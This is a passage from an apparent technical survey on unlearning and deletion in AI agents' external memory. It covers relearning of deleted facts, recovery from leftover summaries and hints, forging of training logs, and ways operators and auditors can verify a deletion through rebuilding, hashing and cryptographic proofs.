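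The averages fit the caption better. Memory raised the score for retained authors by 21.9 points but the score for forgotten authors by only 4.0, and a memory covering all 200 authors should have helped with both. In a published example about Raven Marais, one of the forgotten authors, the model with the search tool described a different author, Simon Makoni, as one would expect if there was no page about Marais. With memory, it correctly mentioned that Marais's mother was a zoologist, which it had left out when answering alone. Either the memory contained this fact, or other records prompted the model to recall it from its weights.

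If the first explanation is right, the experimenters left the facts in memory that the agent could read, and cleaning that memory would solve the problem. If the second is right, the weights were not fully unlearned. Some of the increase could also be accidental, because answers about different authors often share words. The reply about Makoni scored 16.9%, which is above the average for forgotten authors with search. An agent built only from the retained authors would show how high accidental scores are. The paper describes such a reference agent but reports no results for it.

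The results with search provide little evidence about reacquisition, regardless of what the pages contained, because the models were mostly failing to use the tool. Search halved the score for retained authors as well, and Qwen3 gave empty answers to between 24% and 58% of questions.

### Supplying the fact again in a prompt

Deleted information can also come back when someone provides it to the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that for this reason even exact unlearning can't stop a model from using forbidden knowledge. In its example, developers remove all of a model's knowledge of tigers so that it can't reason about them. The model still has the concepts of a cat, of being big and of being striped, some of which it needs for zebras. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat and then ask questions about tigers. This would work even on a model that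 had never encountered tigers, so better unlearning can't prevent it. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter prompts and answers.

The argument is convincing for dangerous general knowledge, such as how to make a bomb. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave out unlearning for privacy, and the argument is weaker there because private facts are usually arbitrary. A model can reconstruct the concept of a tiger from its features, but it can't infer from general knowledge that a particular firm had a dispute with Norvik. If the user mentions the dispute in a prompt, the user has supplied the information and the model hasn't recovered it.

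Bogen and colleagues describe a case where the prompt and the weights each supply part of the answer. Developers retrain a model without one person's data, and a user then enters that person's address and age group. The model combines these details with patterns it learned from similar people's data and infers something about the person's health. Because both the prompt and the weights contribute, it is hard to decide who is to blame. Shumailov and colleagues raise the same question about a user who adds a harmless fact that the model uses to derive a dangerous one. They compare it to the old debate over whether a tool's maker shares responsibility for its use.

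Bogen and colleagues point out that a system needs information about Spiderman to recognise and block pictures of him. A filter for the Norvik dispute would likewise need to keep some description of what the user wanted deleted. Saleh and colleagues reduce this problem by storing only a keyed fingerprint of the secret, a code computed from its exact text with a secret key. But a paraphrase has a different fingerprint, so the filter would miss it.

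Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, take nearly the opposite view for harmless but protected content, such as a user's own records. They want a model to forget such content but still be able to use it when the user supplies it again. They made two models unlearn facts about authors from the TOFU benchmark, then asked about those facts with the correct answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods impaired the models' ability to use that answer. After representation misdirection, the smaller model, Gemma-2B, scored 0.00 out of 1 and produced meaningless syllables.

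Their remedy adds a third term to the usual unlearning loss:

$$\lambda_c\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_w(\cdot \mid q, c) \,\|\, p_{orig}(\cdot \mid q, c)\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question and $c$ is a text that contains the answer. The term penalises the unlearned model $p_w$ for responding differently from the original model $p_{orig}$ when given $c$. Adding it raised Gemma's score from 0.00 to 0.99 with the answer in the prompt, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 without it. After NPO, the first score rose from 0.81 to 0.98, but the second also rose, from 0.19 to 0.25, so the model had forgotten slightly less.

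Comparison with a never-exposed control supports Peng and colleagues. A model that never learned a fact can use it normally when someone supplies it. If an unlearned model can't, that difference is a residual influence of the deleted data.

However, a model that readily uses forgotten facts will also use them when they come from a leftover summary. Chen and colleagues instead train their model to ignore forgotten facts. Which behaviour is better depends on where the fact came from. If the user mentions the dispute again on day 12 and asks for a letter to the firm's lawyers, an assistant that refused to discuss it couldn't help. If the dispute comes from the day-5 summary, the mistake was leaving that summary in memory, and training the model to ignore it would only hide the mistake.

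### When the fact is public

Suppose newspapers have covered the dispute, and on day 12 the user asks whether Norvik is a reliable supplier. The assistant searches the web, finds an article and reports the dispute. The deletion has not failed when measured against the never-exposed control, because the control would have done the same.

The comparison should include the decision to search. If the user asks only for a purchasing plan, the control has little reason to look for lawsuits. If the assistant investigates Norvik's legal troubles more often than the control does, the deleted remark still influences it, perhaps through a surviving note, even if everything it finds is public. The remark also included this firm's decision to avoid Norvik, which no newspaper reported. If the assistant repeats that, it must have a source other than the news.

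Sometimes a provider must prevent disclosure of information, whatever its source. It may have to stop its model from reproducing passages of a copyrighted book, for example. An agent that copies such a passage from a website violates this obligation even if its weights no longer contain the passage. Chen and colleagues have such obligations in mind, and they don't claim that every retrieval from a named source is a failure of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues note that a person's request to delete training data, by contrast, may have nothing to do with what the model outputs.

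It therefore seems best to judge a deletion by whether the original exposure to the information still affects the agent's behaviour, and to judge disclosure separately, by whatever rule forbids it. Counting every mention of a public fact as a failed deletion would favour assistants that refuse to discuss the news.

The assistant may save what it read in the article, which creates a new memory of the dispute two days after the user deleted the old one. The new record should name the newspaper as its source so that the user can see that the deletion worked and decide whether to delete this record too.

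## Which relearning results carry over to external memory

A surviving summary, a handful of hints or a newspaper article can each make a deleted memory seem to return. It is tempting to explain all of this as relearning, with an argument like the following:

1. Unlearning leaves information in a model's weights, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.
2. Deleting an agent's memory is a similar operation.
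3. So a deleted memory will come back after a small prompt or cue.

The first premise holds for the common unlearning methods, though not for models that never trained on the data. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion goes too far because it treats a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues tried to revive a badly damaged model, and only fine-tuning worked. Prompting the model and storing its weights at lower precision had almost no effect, although lower precision has revived unlearned knowledge in other studies.

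The second premise is the weak one.

### Shared numbers and separate records

Unlearning is difficult partly because many facts depend on the same weights. Dang and colleagues found that after models had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, fine-tuning them on text from one subject also restored knowledge of the other. This does not happen in a store of separate records, where restoring a deleted note about office hours from a backup does not restore the deleted note about Norvik.

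*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why unlearned knowledge returns so easily to a model's weights. A model's hidden representations vary strongly in a few directions, called dominant components, and weakly in many others. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor components last longer. Once software has erased a text record, no weaker version of it remains, so the only remaining concern is copies stored elsewhere.

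Fine-tuning also changes the system, whereas retrieval only reads it. Each training step changes the weights a little, so a model can become steadily more likely to produce a fact even if no single step contains it. Saleh and colleagues let their testing programs send up to ten questions about each deleted secret, but 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries came with the first question. This is what one would expect if the answer either was in memory or wasn't, and further questions did nothing to restore it.

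The difference shrinks when the agent writes to memory as well as reading from it, because summaries and condensed vectors each combine several records. The second premise is therefore false for a flat store and becomes more accurate as an agent combines more of its memories. Because the premise's accuracy varies, it seems better to judge each relearning result separately than to draw a general conclusion.

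### Passing an output test does not show removal

This result carries over in full, and *MemCut* provides the clearest evidence. It measures recovery of a deleted fact in two ways. In native recovery, the agent searches its own memory and answers a multiple-choice question. In residual recovery, the same model receives every surviving item that came from the disclosure or from messages hinting at the fact. The difference between the two shows what the agent still stores but fails to find.

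One system stored whole conversation sessions and used the model GLM-5.3-Flash. After the software deleted the disclosure and ten more messages, the agent answered 4.2% of the questions correctly. The same model answered 54.2% correctly when given the surviving hints directly. The deletion would have looked nearly perfect if judged by the agent's own answers.

Deletion can make such a test less reliable. In a store that keeps and retrieves individual messages, the agent's own search missed 5–9% of the recoverable facts before any deletion and 76–82% after the most thorough clean-up. The clean-up removes what a search finds easily, so the remaining hints tend to be ones that later searches also miss.

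### Related cues restore more than unrelated ones

Memory shows a similar pattern for a different reason. Agents search by similarity, so a question that resembles a leftover note is more likely to retrieve it. In the single-message store with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, *MemCut* found that after the disclosure was gone, agents recovered 77.0% of facts about the order of events but only 18.4% of facts that depended on a chain of people and companies. Residual recovery was 99.1% for both, so the information had survived equally well. But questions about events shared dates and times with the relevant messages, while the chains linked messages with little wording in common.

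It isn't clear that relearning in a model's weights depends on training with text that shares a subject with the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* repeated the *BLUR* experiments with the same number of training steps for every text, and most of the advantage of related subjects disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back the unlearned material about as well as text about the books.

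In another of its experiments, models had unlearned the full names of fictitious authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the names, training on questions about the same authors' birthplaces and jobs did not bring the names back, although the published example of such a question contains the name. Training on questions that asked for other authors' names brought the unlearned names back within a few steps. This second result does not carry over to external memory, where an agent's search for the name of an author from Taipei will not restore a deleted record about an author from Kuwait.

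To check whether a memory has been deleted, a tester should choose questions based on what the memory's search engine would find, not on what revives knowledge in a model's weights. One question closely matched to each item likely to remain after deletion is more useful than many loosely related questions.

### Restoration needs something left behind

Training a model on text that contains a fact can restore that fact to the weights even after complete removal, but reading an external memory store cannot add a fact to the store.

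Experiments are consistent with this. *MemCut* removed both the disclosure and every message marked as a hint, and a model that read the rest of the conversation recovered none of the facts. When Saleh and colleagues left one part of a code out of memory, no agent produced the whole code. The relearning result therefore carries over to external memory in a stricter form. If an agent repeats a deleted fact that it could not have guessed, the fact or enough parts to reconstruct it must still be in the agent's memory, weights, running session or something its tools can reach.

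### Removing one item can damage others

Damage to a model's other abilities can make unlearning look more durable than it is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning them and measuring how much hazardous knowledge returned. A version made by representation misdirection regained 27 percentage points. Some others regained little only because they no longer worked properly on anything. Xu and colleagues produced the same effect with extreme gradient ascent. Even fine-tuning on the forgotten text raised accuracy from zero to only 2.1%, and accuracy on retained data was 1.8%.

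Memory software can also pass a deletion test by erasing far too much. Xie and colleagues guard against this in BEMULA by multiplying a score for forgetting by a score for remaining useful, so an agent that wipes its whole memory scores zero.

In external memory, the damage comes instead from deleting shared summaries or the wrong records. In one of the systems in *MemCut*, a search proposed twenty messages for deletion, of which three on average were hints. The software deleted ten of the twenty, so on average at least seven of the deleted messages were not hints.

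This finding carries over only in part, because damage to external memory is much easier to limit. The software can list the items it is about to delete and show the list to the user. If it keeps a temporary copy, it can also restore anything erased by mistake. A training step doesn't provide a list of the facts it will affect.

### Never storing is safer than removing later

Keeping data out of a model's weights is much better than trying to remove it later, because no practical method removes it reliably. With external memory, how much better depends on what the agent wrote before the deletion.

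If the Norvik user had changed their mind on day 4, erasing the assistant's only record of the dispute would have had the same effect as never storing it, because the assistant had not yet summarised it. By day 10, there was also a summary and a purchasing plan. Similarly, in the main experiment by Saleh and colleagues, only agents that had summarised the secret before the deletion revealed it. An operator could wait a few days before summarising new messages, so that early changes of mind are easy to honour.

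Even if a remark is never stored, the fact it disclosed can sometimes be recovered. The single-message store in *MemCut* derives nothing from its messages, so deleting the disclosure leaves the same records as never saving it. But 96–99% of the facts could still be recovered from hints in the other messages. A user who wrote those messages but never stated the secret would have been no safer.

### Rebuilding from clean data is more reliable than patching

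*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* found that retrained models resist relearning better than adjusted ones. The advantage of rebuilding carries over to anything an agent has written from several sources, such as a summary. Patching a summary requires finding every trace of the deleted remark, while rebuilding it requires only a list of the sources that are still allowed. In Yao and colleagues' test with a revoked preference, removing the forbidden wording missed a paraphrase, whereas rebuilding by replay matched the control.

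How well rebuilding works in practice is less certain. Chen and colleagues found that none of the hidden codes survived once the software had written a new summary from cleaned text. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes what appears to be the same audit, but reports that a new summary only reduced the share of surviving codes on Gemma from 20% to 11%, while purging both the text and the summary removed them all. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment. If the survey's figures are right, software should check a rebuilt summary before the agent uses it.

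It is also hard to make the messages clean enough to rebuild a summary from. If they still hint at the dispute, the new summary may state it again. Rebuilding has no advantage for a separate record, since erasing the record gives the same result.

### What counts as relearning

In research on model weights, relearning means that further training brings back unlearned information faster or more fully than it teaches the same information to a control model that never saw it. In BEMULA, Xie and colleagues use "relearning" to mean that an agent can still learn a new fact of the same kind after a request to forget. For example, an agent that was asked to forget a user's old home address should still be able to remember a new one. The tested systems learned the new fact in 71% to 100% of cases. A high relearning score is therefore good in BEMULA but a sign of failed unlearning in tests on weights.

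Some failures on this measure don't come from the request to forget. The simplest memory system, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, learned 71.1% of the new facts, but it remembered only 75.9% of ordinary facts in dialogues without requests to forget. So most of its failures were probably ordinary failures of storage or search. If an agent refused to learn a new address because it had been told to forget an old one, that would be a residual influence of the deletion.

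### Five hard cases

The definition gives a clear answer in some cases and a conditional one in others:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A summary survives | Incomplete deletion |
| The parts of a secret survive with a public rule for joining them | Incomplete deletion if the parts came from the secret |
| A fact follows from retained records | Neither, unless the request covered the conclusion |
| A compressed vector still carries the remark | Incomplete deletion, though later updates could cause relearning |
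| The agent is fine-tuned on its own logs | Depends on what the logs and the weights contained |

The day-5 summary is the easy case. The agent reads a text that the software should have erased, and no training takes place.

In Saleh and colleagues' experiment with split codes, the agent had the parts in memory only because it had received the secret, and the control had none of them. The parts were therefore derived copies, even though no single record contained the code. They would not be derived copies if the user had mentioned the region, the word and the number on separate occasions for unrelated reasons, because the control would then have all three and could join them just as easily.

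Facts that follow from independent records are harder to classify, and *MemCut* gives a precise condition for forgetting them. Let $D$ be the messages that state a secret, and call a set of other messages sufficient if together they imply it and no smaller part of the set does. Deleting the messages $X$ forgets the secret when

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every sufficient set } S$$

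Deletion has to remove every statement of the secret and break every combination of hints that reveals it. In one example, the secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. The inference has four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each link and either is enough, so there are $2^4 = 16$ sets of messages that are sufficient to infer the secret.

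Deleting both messages about the marriage makes the secret unrecoverable, but deleting one message for each of the four links does not, because the other four messages still complete the chain. In the published run, the clean-up deleted two hints from different links, and the secret remained recoverable. The clean-up could have deleted eight more messages but found no other hints among its twenty candidates.

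Images can also help a model infer deleted facts. *MemLeak* (2026) deleted facts about users and showed a model the images that remained. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out 12.0% of the deleted facts when shown images belonging to other facts, for instance from a workplace object in the background. With unrelated images, the rate was 0.3%.

Whether such an inference counts as a failed deletion depends on the request. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes independent, correlated facts in a deletion only when the request covers them, which seems right. "Delete what I told you on day 3" doesn't cover an old invoice, but "make sure nobody can find out about the dispute" might. The inference isn't relearning in either case, because nothing has trained the system to make it.

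Deleting information from a compressed vector can be more like unlearning in weights. Suppose the agent condenses the week's messages into one vector. If the software erases the day-3 record but leaves the vector unchanged, the deletion is incomplete, just as it would be if a summary survived. If the software instead adjusts the vector's numbers until the model stops mentioning Norvik, that would be approximate unlearning outside the weights. If the agent later trained the vector on new messages and the dispute returned, the only difference from relearning in weights would be where the numbers are stored, so it would make sense to call this relearning too.

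Researchers could test this by giving the same new messages to the adjusted vector and to one computed without the remark, then comparing the two. Saleh and colleagues list learned and compressed memory among the problems their benchmark leaves open, so the expectation that such vectors would relearn deleted information is an inference from results on model weights.

Fine-tuning an agent on its own logs can have three results. If the logs still contain the Norvik remark and the weights never did, the model learns it for the first time, because the deletion missed the logs. If the model had unlearned the remark and the logs only mention Norvik's deliveries, but the dispute returns, that is relearning in the strict sense. If the model had unlearned the remark and the logs contain it, what the model recovers is mixed with what it learns from the logs, and only a control given the same fine-tuning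 can separate the two.

To prevent the first result, the survey by Xu and colleagues adds a third part to closure deletion:

$$Cl = \text{Seed} \cup \text{Desc} \cup \text{Restore}$$

Seed contains the items that hold the target, Desc contains everything derived from them, and Restore contains whatever could put the information back, such as a saved snapshot. The survey also lists logs and training queues among the places a deletion may have to cover. In the Norvik case, the backup from day 9 is harmless unless someone restores it, which would completely undo the deletion.

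### Does memory escape the problem or reproduce it?

The argument that external memory avoids the relearning problem depends on memories being stored as separate records. Erasing a record from a flat store is exact, so the deletion needs no relearning test, and no cue can recover a record that doesn't exist. On this view, whenever a deleted memory seems to return, the cause is ordinary, such as a missed copy or a new source, and better bookkeeping can deal with it.

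The counterargument is that finding all the relevant records can be nearly as hard as finding the relevant weights. Besides the derived copies that Lin and colleagues describe, many separate messages may hint at a fact. A secret in *MemCut* has about eight hints, each in a different session, and on average sixteen different sets of these hints are each enough to infer the secret.

A language model chose ten messages to delete besides the disclosure, although three well-chosen ones would have been enough for an average secret. After the deletions, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable, depending on the memory system and the model. The main obstacle was the search for candidate messages, which found only about half the hints. Deleting all twenty candidates still left 43–72% of the secrets recoverable. Choosing the ten messages from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered recovery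 by 12 to 24 percentage points. The clean-up removed the most prominent traces and left the rest, as does unlearning that changes only a model's dominant components.

These experiments used invented secrets with deliberately scattered hints, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary remarks contain such hints. The experiments do show that keeping memories in separate, readable records is not enough to make a secret unrecoverable. The opposing case is therefore convincing for users who want secrecy. If the user only wants to undo the effect of having told the agent something, independent hints don't matter, and the first case is stronger.

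The two problems also differ in how they respond to further work. Across 132 settings, *MemCut* found that the percentage of recoverable secrets depended almost entirely on $k$, the average number of hints deleted:

$$\text{recoverable} \approx 13\,(8.2 - k)$$

Each additional hint that the software found and deleted lowered recovery by about 13 percentage points. About 42% of the secrets were recoverable after five deletions and about 16% after seven. These are averages for these particular clean-up methods, and deleting two well-chosen hints can be enough to make a single secret unrecoverable. A deleted hint stays deleted unless someone restores a backup or the agent writes it down again. In a model's weights, by contrast, later fine-tuning can restore an unlearned fact, even when the new training text is unrelated to it.

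## What can be verified about a deletion

On day 10 the assistant replies that it has deleted the memory about Norvik, and that reply is the user's only evidence. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes the same situation at Facebook, where users can request the deletion of everything connected to their account but get no proof that it happened. Whether an assistant's provider could offer better evidence depends on who is checking and what they can inspect.

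### Who checks, and what they can check

The operator (the company that runs the assistant) can inspect every file and usually wants to find its own mistakes. A user sees the conversation and perhaps a page of saved memories, and has to trust that the page is complete. An outside auditor, such as a data protection authority, may get access for a few days but must consider that the operator may have prepared for the visit.

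Any of them could check the stored state (what the files or weights contain now), the procedure (which program ran on which data) or the behaviour of the agent:

| | Stored state | Procedure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can read everything | Can rerun it | Can compare with a control |
| User | Sees what the operator displays | Needs a proof from the operator | Can ask questions, usually without a control |
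| Auditor | Can read what the operator hands over | Can rerun it or check a proof | Can compare with a control, if the operator supplies both agents |

An honest operator needs these checks too. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) report that penalties over the right to be forgotten occur about once every nine days under the General Data Protection Regulation. They take this as a sign that engineers still treat the right as simple deletion and implement it badly.

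The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides verification methods for trained models into behavioural and parametric. Paired behavioural tests can reveal residual influence, but they cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Inspecting the parameters directly would avoid that limit if it could establish whether any influence remains.

### Why final weights cannot prove unlearning

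Suppose the provider fine-tuned its model on the firm's conversations, later claims to have unlearned the Norvik remark, and gives an auditor the final weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the auditor cannot confirm the claim by inspecting those weights, because training could have produced the same weights with or without the remark.

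Their reason lies in how training uses data. Each step processes a minibatch, a small group of $b$ examples, and moves the weights $w$ by the average of the examples' gradients $g_i$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

A minibatch affects the weights only through the average of its gradients. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients 2 and 4, where the 4 comes from the remark, have an average gradient of 3. Two other examples with gradients 1 and 5 have the same average, so they move the weight by the same amount. Someone who sees only the resulting weight can't tell which pair the provider used.

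Exact coincidences are rare in a model with millions of weights, but near ones become easier to find as minibatches grow. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of $b$ randomly chosen examples, $\mu$ its expected value and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of a single example's gradient, then

$$P\left(\|\bar g - \mu\| \ge \epsilon\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

Doubling the minibatch halves this bound. With large minibatches, almost any two will move the weights in nearly the same way.

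Thudi and colleagues also reject training logs as evidence of deletion, although a log contains the minibatch and the weights before and after each step, so an auditor can recompute any step. The provider already has the genuine log and can replace the minibatches that contained the deleted example with others that give nearly the same step, which they call forging. The edited log then describes training without the example, although the weights haven't changed. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with minibatches of 1,000, the distance between the forged and real steps was only about $10^{-6}$.

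Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so a provider can at most show that it ran an algorithm that outsiders can audit. Even when a method has a proved bound, as the certified removal of Guo and colleagues does, someone still has to check that the provider ran it, because the bound describes only what the algorithm does.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, dispute the part about logs. Recomputing a training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. An auditor who measures this noise can reject any step with a larger error. When a forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise at two common levels of numerical precision, and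 about 100 times in a third, coarser format. When the forger had to replace only one example, the error ranged from roughly the level of the noise to nearly 100,000 times it. The forger has to succeed at every step that used the example, so existing forgeries are easy to detect overall.

Choosing the threshold is harder. For the digit classifier, the noise was about $10^{-8}$ on one type of processor, but an honest provider's log from another type could be off by as much as $10^{-6}$, which is also the size of the forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported. An auditor using a different type of processor from the provider would have to reject some honest providers or accept some forgeries. The error was zero with the original hardware and software and settings that fix the order of the additions, so an auditor with that setup could demand an exact match.

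Suliman and colleagues make a good case that logs are stronger evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggest, at least for small models (the largest they tested had fewer than six million weights). Their reply doesn't help an auditor who has only the final weights and so has nothing to recompute. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, also found that a dishonest provider could pass both main types of verification while keeping information from the deleted data.

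The auditor could test the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the deleted information. An auditor can run this test, but a model that has only suppressed the information might pass it.

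### Proving that the procedure ran

If only the procedure can be audited, the provider needs to prove that it followed the procedure. Cryptographers have built proofs of computation, which are short certificates that a given program produced a given result. Anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the program, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the private data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes a model or dataset without disclosing it, so the provider can't substitute another later.

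Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, combine these tools as follows:

1. The provider commits to its training data and its model, and proves that an agreed training procedure produced the model from the data.
2. When a user requests a deletion, the provider removes the record, updates the model by an agreed unlearning procedure, and proves that it did both.
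3. The user receives a separate proof that the record is absent from the new dataset.
4. With every later update, the provider proves that no deleted record has come back.

They implemented this for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. The agreed procedure can be full retraining or an approximate method, and the proof shows only that the procedure ran. Relearning tests have shown that information can be recovered after gradient ascent, so a proof that a provider applied gradient ascent would not establish that the information is gone.

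The scheme leaves two further gaps, which its authors acknowledge. The provider could add the deleted data again under another user's name. A public log of all added data might expose this, but an honest user could have submitted the same data independently. The scheme also doesn't prove which model answers users' questions, so a provider could produce every certificate and keep using the old model.

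A proof of computation doesn't prevent forging either, if the provider chooses the minibatches. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects them with a random function whose results outsiders can verify. This doesn't help when another user's example has almost the same gradient as the deleted one, because any minibatch with that example has nearly the same effect as one with the deleted example. The method can only flag such examples. If another firm had also told the provider about a dispute with Norvik, even an honestly retrained model might learn about it.

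Proving a language model's training in this way still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier. Its own method proves only the score that a finished model achieves on texts that an auditor picks after the provider has committed to the weights. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

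An auditor could use this method to prove that a model assigns a low probability to the Norvik remark. The provider couldn't cheat by substituting another model for the test, but it could still pass with a model that merely suppresses the remark.

### The argument for external memory

External memory seems to avoid these difficulties. The argument for checking it directly has four premises:

1. The memory consists of discrete entries.
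2. Someone can read the whole store.
3. Everything the agent remembers influences it through that store.
4. There are no other copies.
5. Therefore, someone can verify a deletion by reading the store and finding that the entry is gone.

For a flat store of dated messages, the first two premises are true, and the objection by Thudi and colleagues has little force. An auditor can check whether the remark is among the entries, without having to infer from a model's parameters whether the remark influenced them. For a realistic assistant, each premise needs some revision.

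The first premise fails once the agent summarizes several messages or condenses them into a vector. The best fix is to keep the original messages and rebuild everything else from them. This has its own privacy drawback, because the operator keeps original messages that it might otherwise have discarded.

Readability, the second premise, is of limited use to an auditor. The purchasing plan from day 7 is readable, but it doesn't mention Norvik, so the auditor would have no reason to connect it with a legal dispute. Embeddings aren't readable at all. The auditor can instead check whether the software produces the same item from the retained messages alone. This doesn't require finding traces of the remark, so it works even for a plan or an embedding whose meaning the auditor can't judge.

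The third premise is false for any fact the model also learned in training. A fact can also bypass the store through a running session or the agent's tools. For a private remark, the provider can use dates to rule out the weights as a source. If it published a hash of the weights on day 1 and still uses those weights on day 11, the model can't have learned anything from a message sent on day 3. Liang and colleagues mention existing systems that can prove a committed model produced a particular answer, which would show that the provider hadn't switched models. The operator also has to end the old session, and a paired behavioural test might then reveal any overlooked routes.

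Nobody can establish the fourth premise, that no other copies exist, by reading the store, because any other copies would be elsewhere. An auditor can check a weaker premise, that the agent can reach no other copies, reasonably well from the agent's permissions and network connections. The weaker premise is enough for removing a planted instruction, which does no harm on a disk the agent never reads. A user who accidentally pasted a password needs there to be no other copies anywhere.

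With these repairs, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that someone with full access can check that the memory the agent can reach is what it would be without the entry. The user lacks that access and still needs a reason to believe that the operator provided the real memory store for inspection.

### Rebuilding the Norvik store

A hash function can make the comparison precise. It turns a file of any size into a short code, and finding two different files with the same code is practically impossible. Suppose that on day 10 the operator erased the Norvik record and had the software write a new summary and a new purchasing plan. On day 11 an auditor checks the result:

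1. The auditor collects the retained messages from days 1 to 10, without the one from day 3.
2. On a clean machine, the same software rebuilds the records, embeddings, summary and plan from these messages.
3. The auditor arranges the items in a fixed order and computes a hash of each one.
4. The auditor does the same for the live store and compares the two lists.

The likely results are:

| Item | Do the hashes match? | Reason |
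|---|---|---|
| Records from days 1 and 8 | Yes | The text is the same |
| Their embeddings | On the same hardware | Other hardware may round the last digits differently |
| Day-5 summary | Perhaps not | The model may choose other words |
| Day-7 plan | Perhaps not | The model may choose other words or other suppliers |

If all the hashes match, the live store contains exactly what this software produces from the retained messages. The day-3 record is gone, and so is anything the software could not have written without it. The auditor can confirm this without understanding any of the items.

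A match doesn't show what the retained messages contain. If the user's separate message about Norvik from day 6 is among them, both stores include it and their hashes still match. A match also doesn't rule out a hidden backup from day 9 on another disk, because the auditor hashed only the files that the operator supplied. The agent might also be reading a different store from the one the auditor hashed.

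A mismatch is harder to interpret. The live summary may still contain the remark, or the model may have written "closes at six" the first time and "shuts at 6 p.m." the second. With a separate hash for each item, the auditor can at least see which items differ. To avoid harmless mismatches, the operator can keep the records needed for an exact replay and note the type of processor. Different processors can round numbers slightly differently, which can change a close choice between two words, and the rest of the summary may then diverge.

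Making the rebuilt store the live one would be simpler. The auditor watches the software write the summary and the plan from the retained messages, and the operator then replaces the old files with the new ones. The model doesn't have to write the same summary twice, and the hashes are needed only to confirm that the operator installed the right files.

A cryptographic proof might one day replace the auditor's presence. If the model always chooses the most probable word, a single pass over the messages and the finished summary can check every choice. Judging by the times Liang and colleagues report, proving one such pass might take two or three minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, provided the messages and summary fit into 512 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since they built their system to prove a model's scores. The estimate still suggests that proving how an agent's summary was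 produced is a far smaller task than proving how a language model was trained.

### Storage that does not reveal its history

Two stores with identical records can still differ on disk, so comparing whole files would be unreliable. For example, deleting the Norvik record can leave a gap that shows that text is missing and perhaps how long it was.

*Anti-persistence* (Naor and Teague, 2001) describes data structures that avoid this. It mentions word processors that keep old versions of a document without the user's knowledge as the most flagrant case of stored data revealing more than it should. In the paper's structures, nobody can work out the order of insertions and deletions from the layout. Keeping records in alphabetical order gives a similar result, because "deliveries go to the back door" always precedes "the office closes at six", whether or not a record about Norvik was ever stored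 with them. But moving records to keep them in order takes time in a large store, so Naor and Teague instead describe a hash table in which inserting or finding a record takes about the same time however many records there are.

Such a layout would make the rebuilt and live stores easier to compare, since equal contents need no longer produce different files.

### Logs and encryption keys

An operator can also keep a log of every deletion and chain the entries together so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. *Agentic Unlearning* includes a log of this kind. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is a hash function, each link is

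$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Changing the third entry changes $h_3$, and therefore $h_4$ and every later link. The operator could recompute the chain after altering an entry, so the protection works only if someone else holds a recent link. A user who received the latest link on day 10 could show on day 20 that the operator had since rewritten entries from before day 10.

The log proves that the operator recorded a deletion and hasn't altered the record since, but not that the data left the disk. Some databases report a deletion after only marking an embedding as deleted. The log shouldn't contain the deleted text. A plain hash of the text is also risky, because someone who suspects a dispute with Norvik can hash a few thousand likely sentences and look for a match. Using a random identifier for the deleted record avoids this.

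Destroying an encryption key, as in the system by Ameur and colleagues, gives more protection against forgotten copies. The auditor then has to verify only that a key of perhaps 32 bytes is gone, which is much easier to manage than a search through years of backups. However, the operator could have copied the key as easily as the remark it encrypted. Hardware that never releases its keys would reduce this risk, but the auditor would then have to trust the manufacturer.

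The user could hold the only decryption key and destroy it. But the assistant needs the remark in readable form to plan purchases, and the operator could save a copy at that point.

### A definition that includes other people

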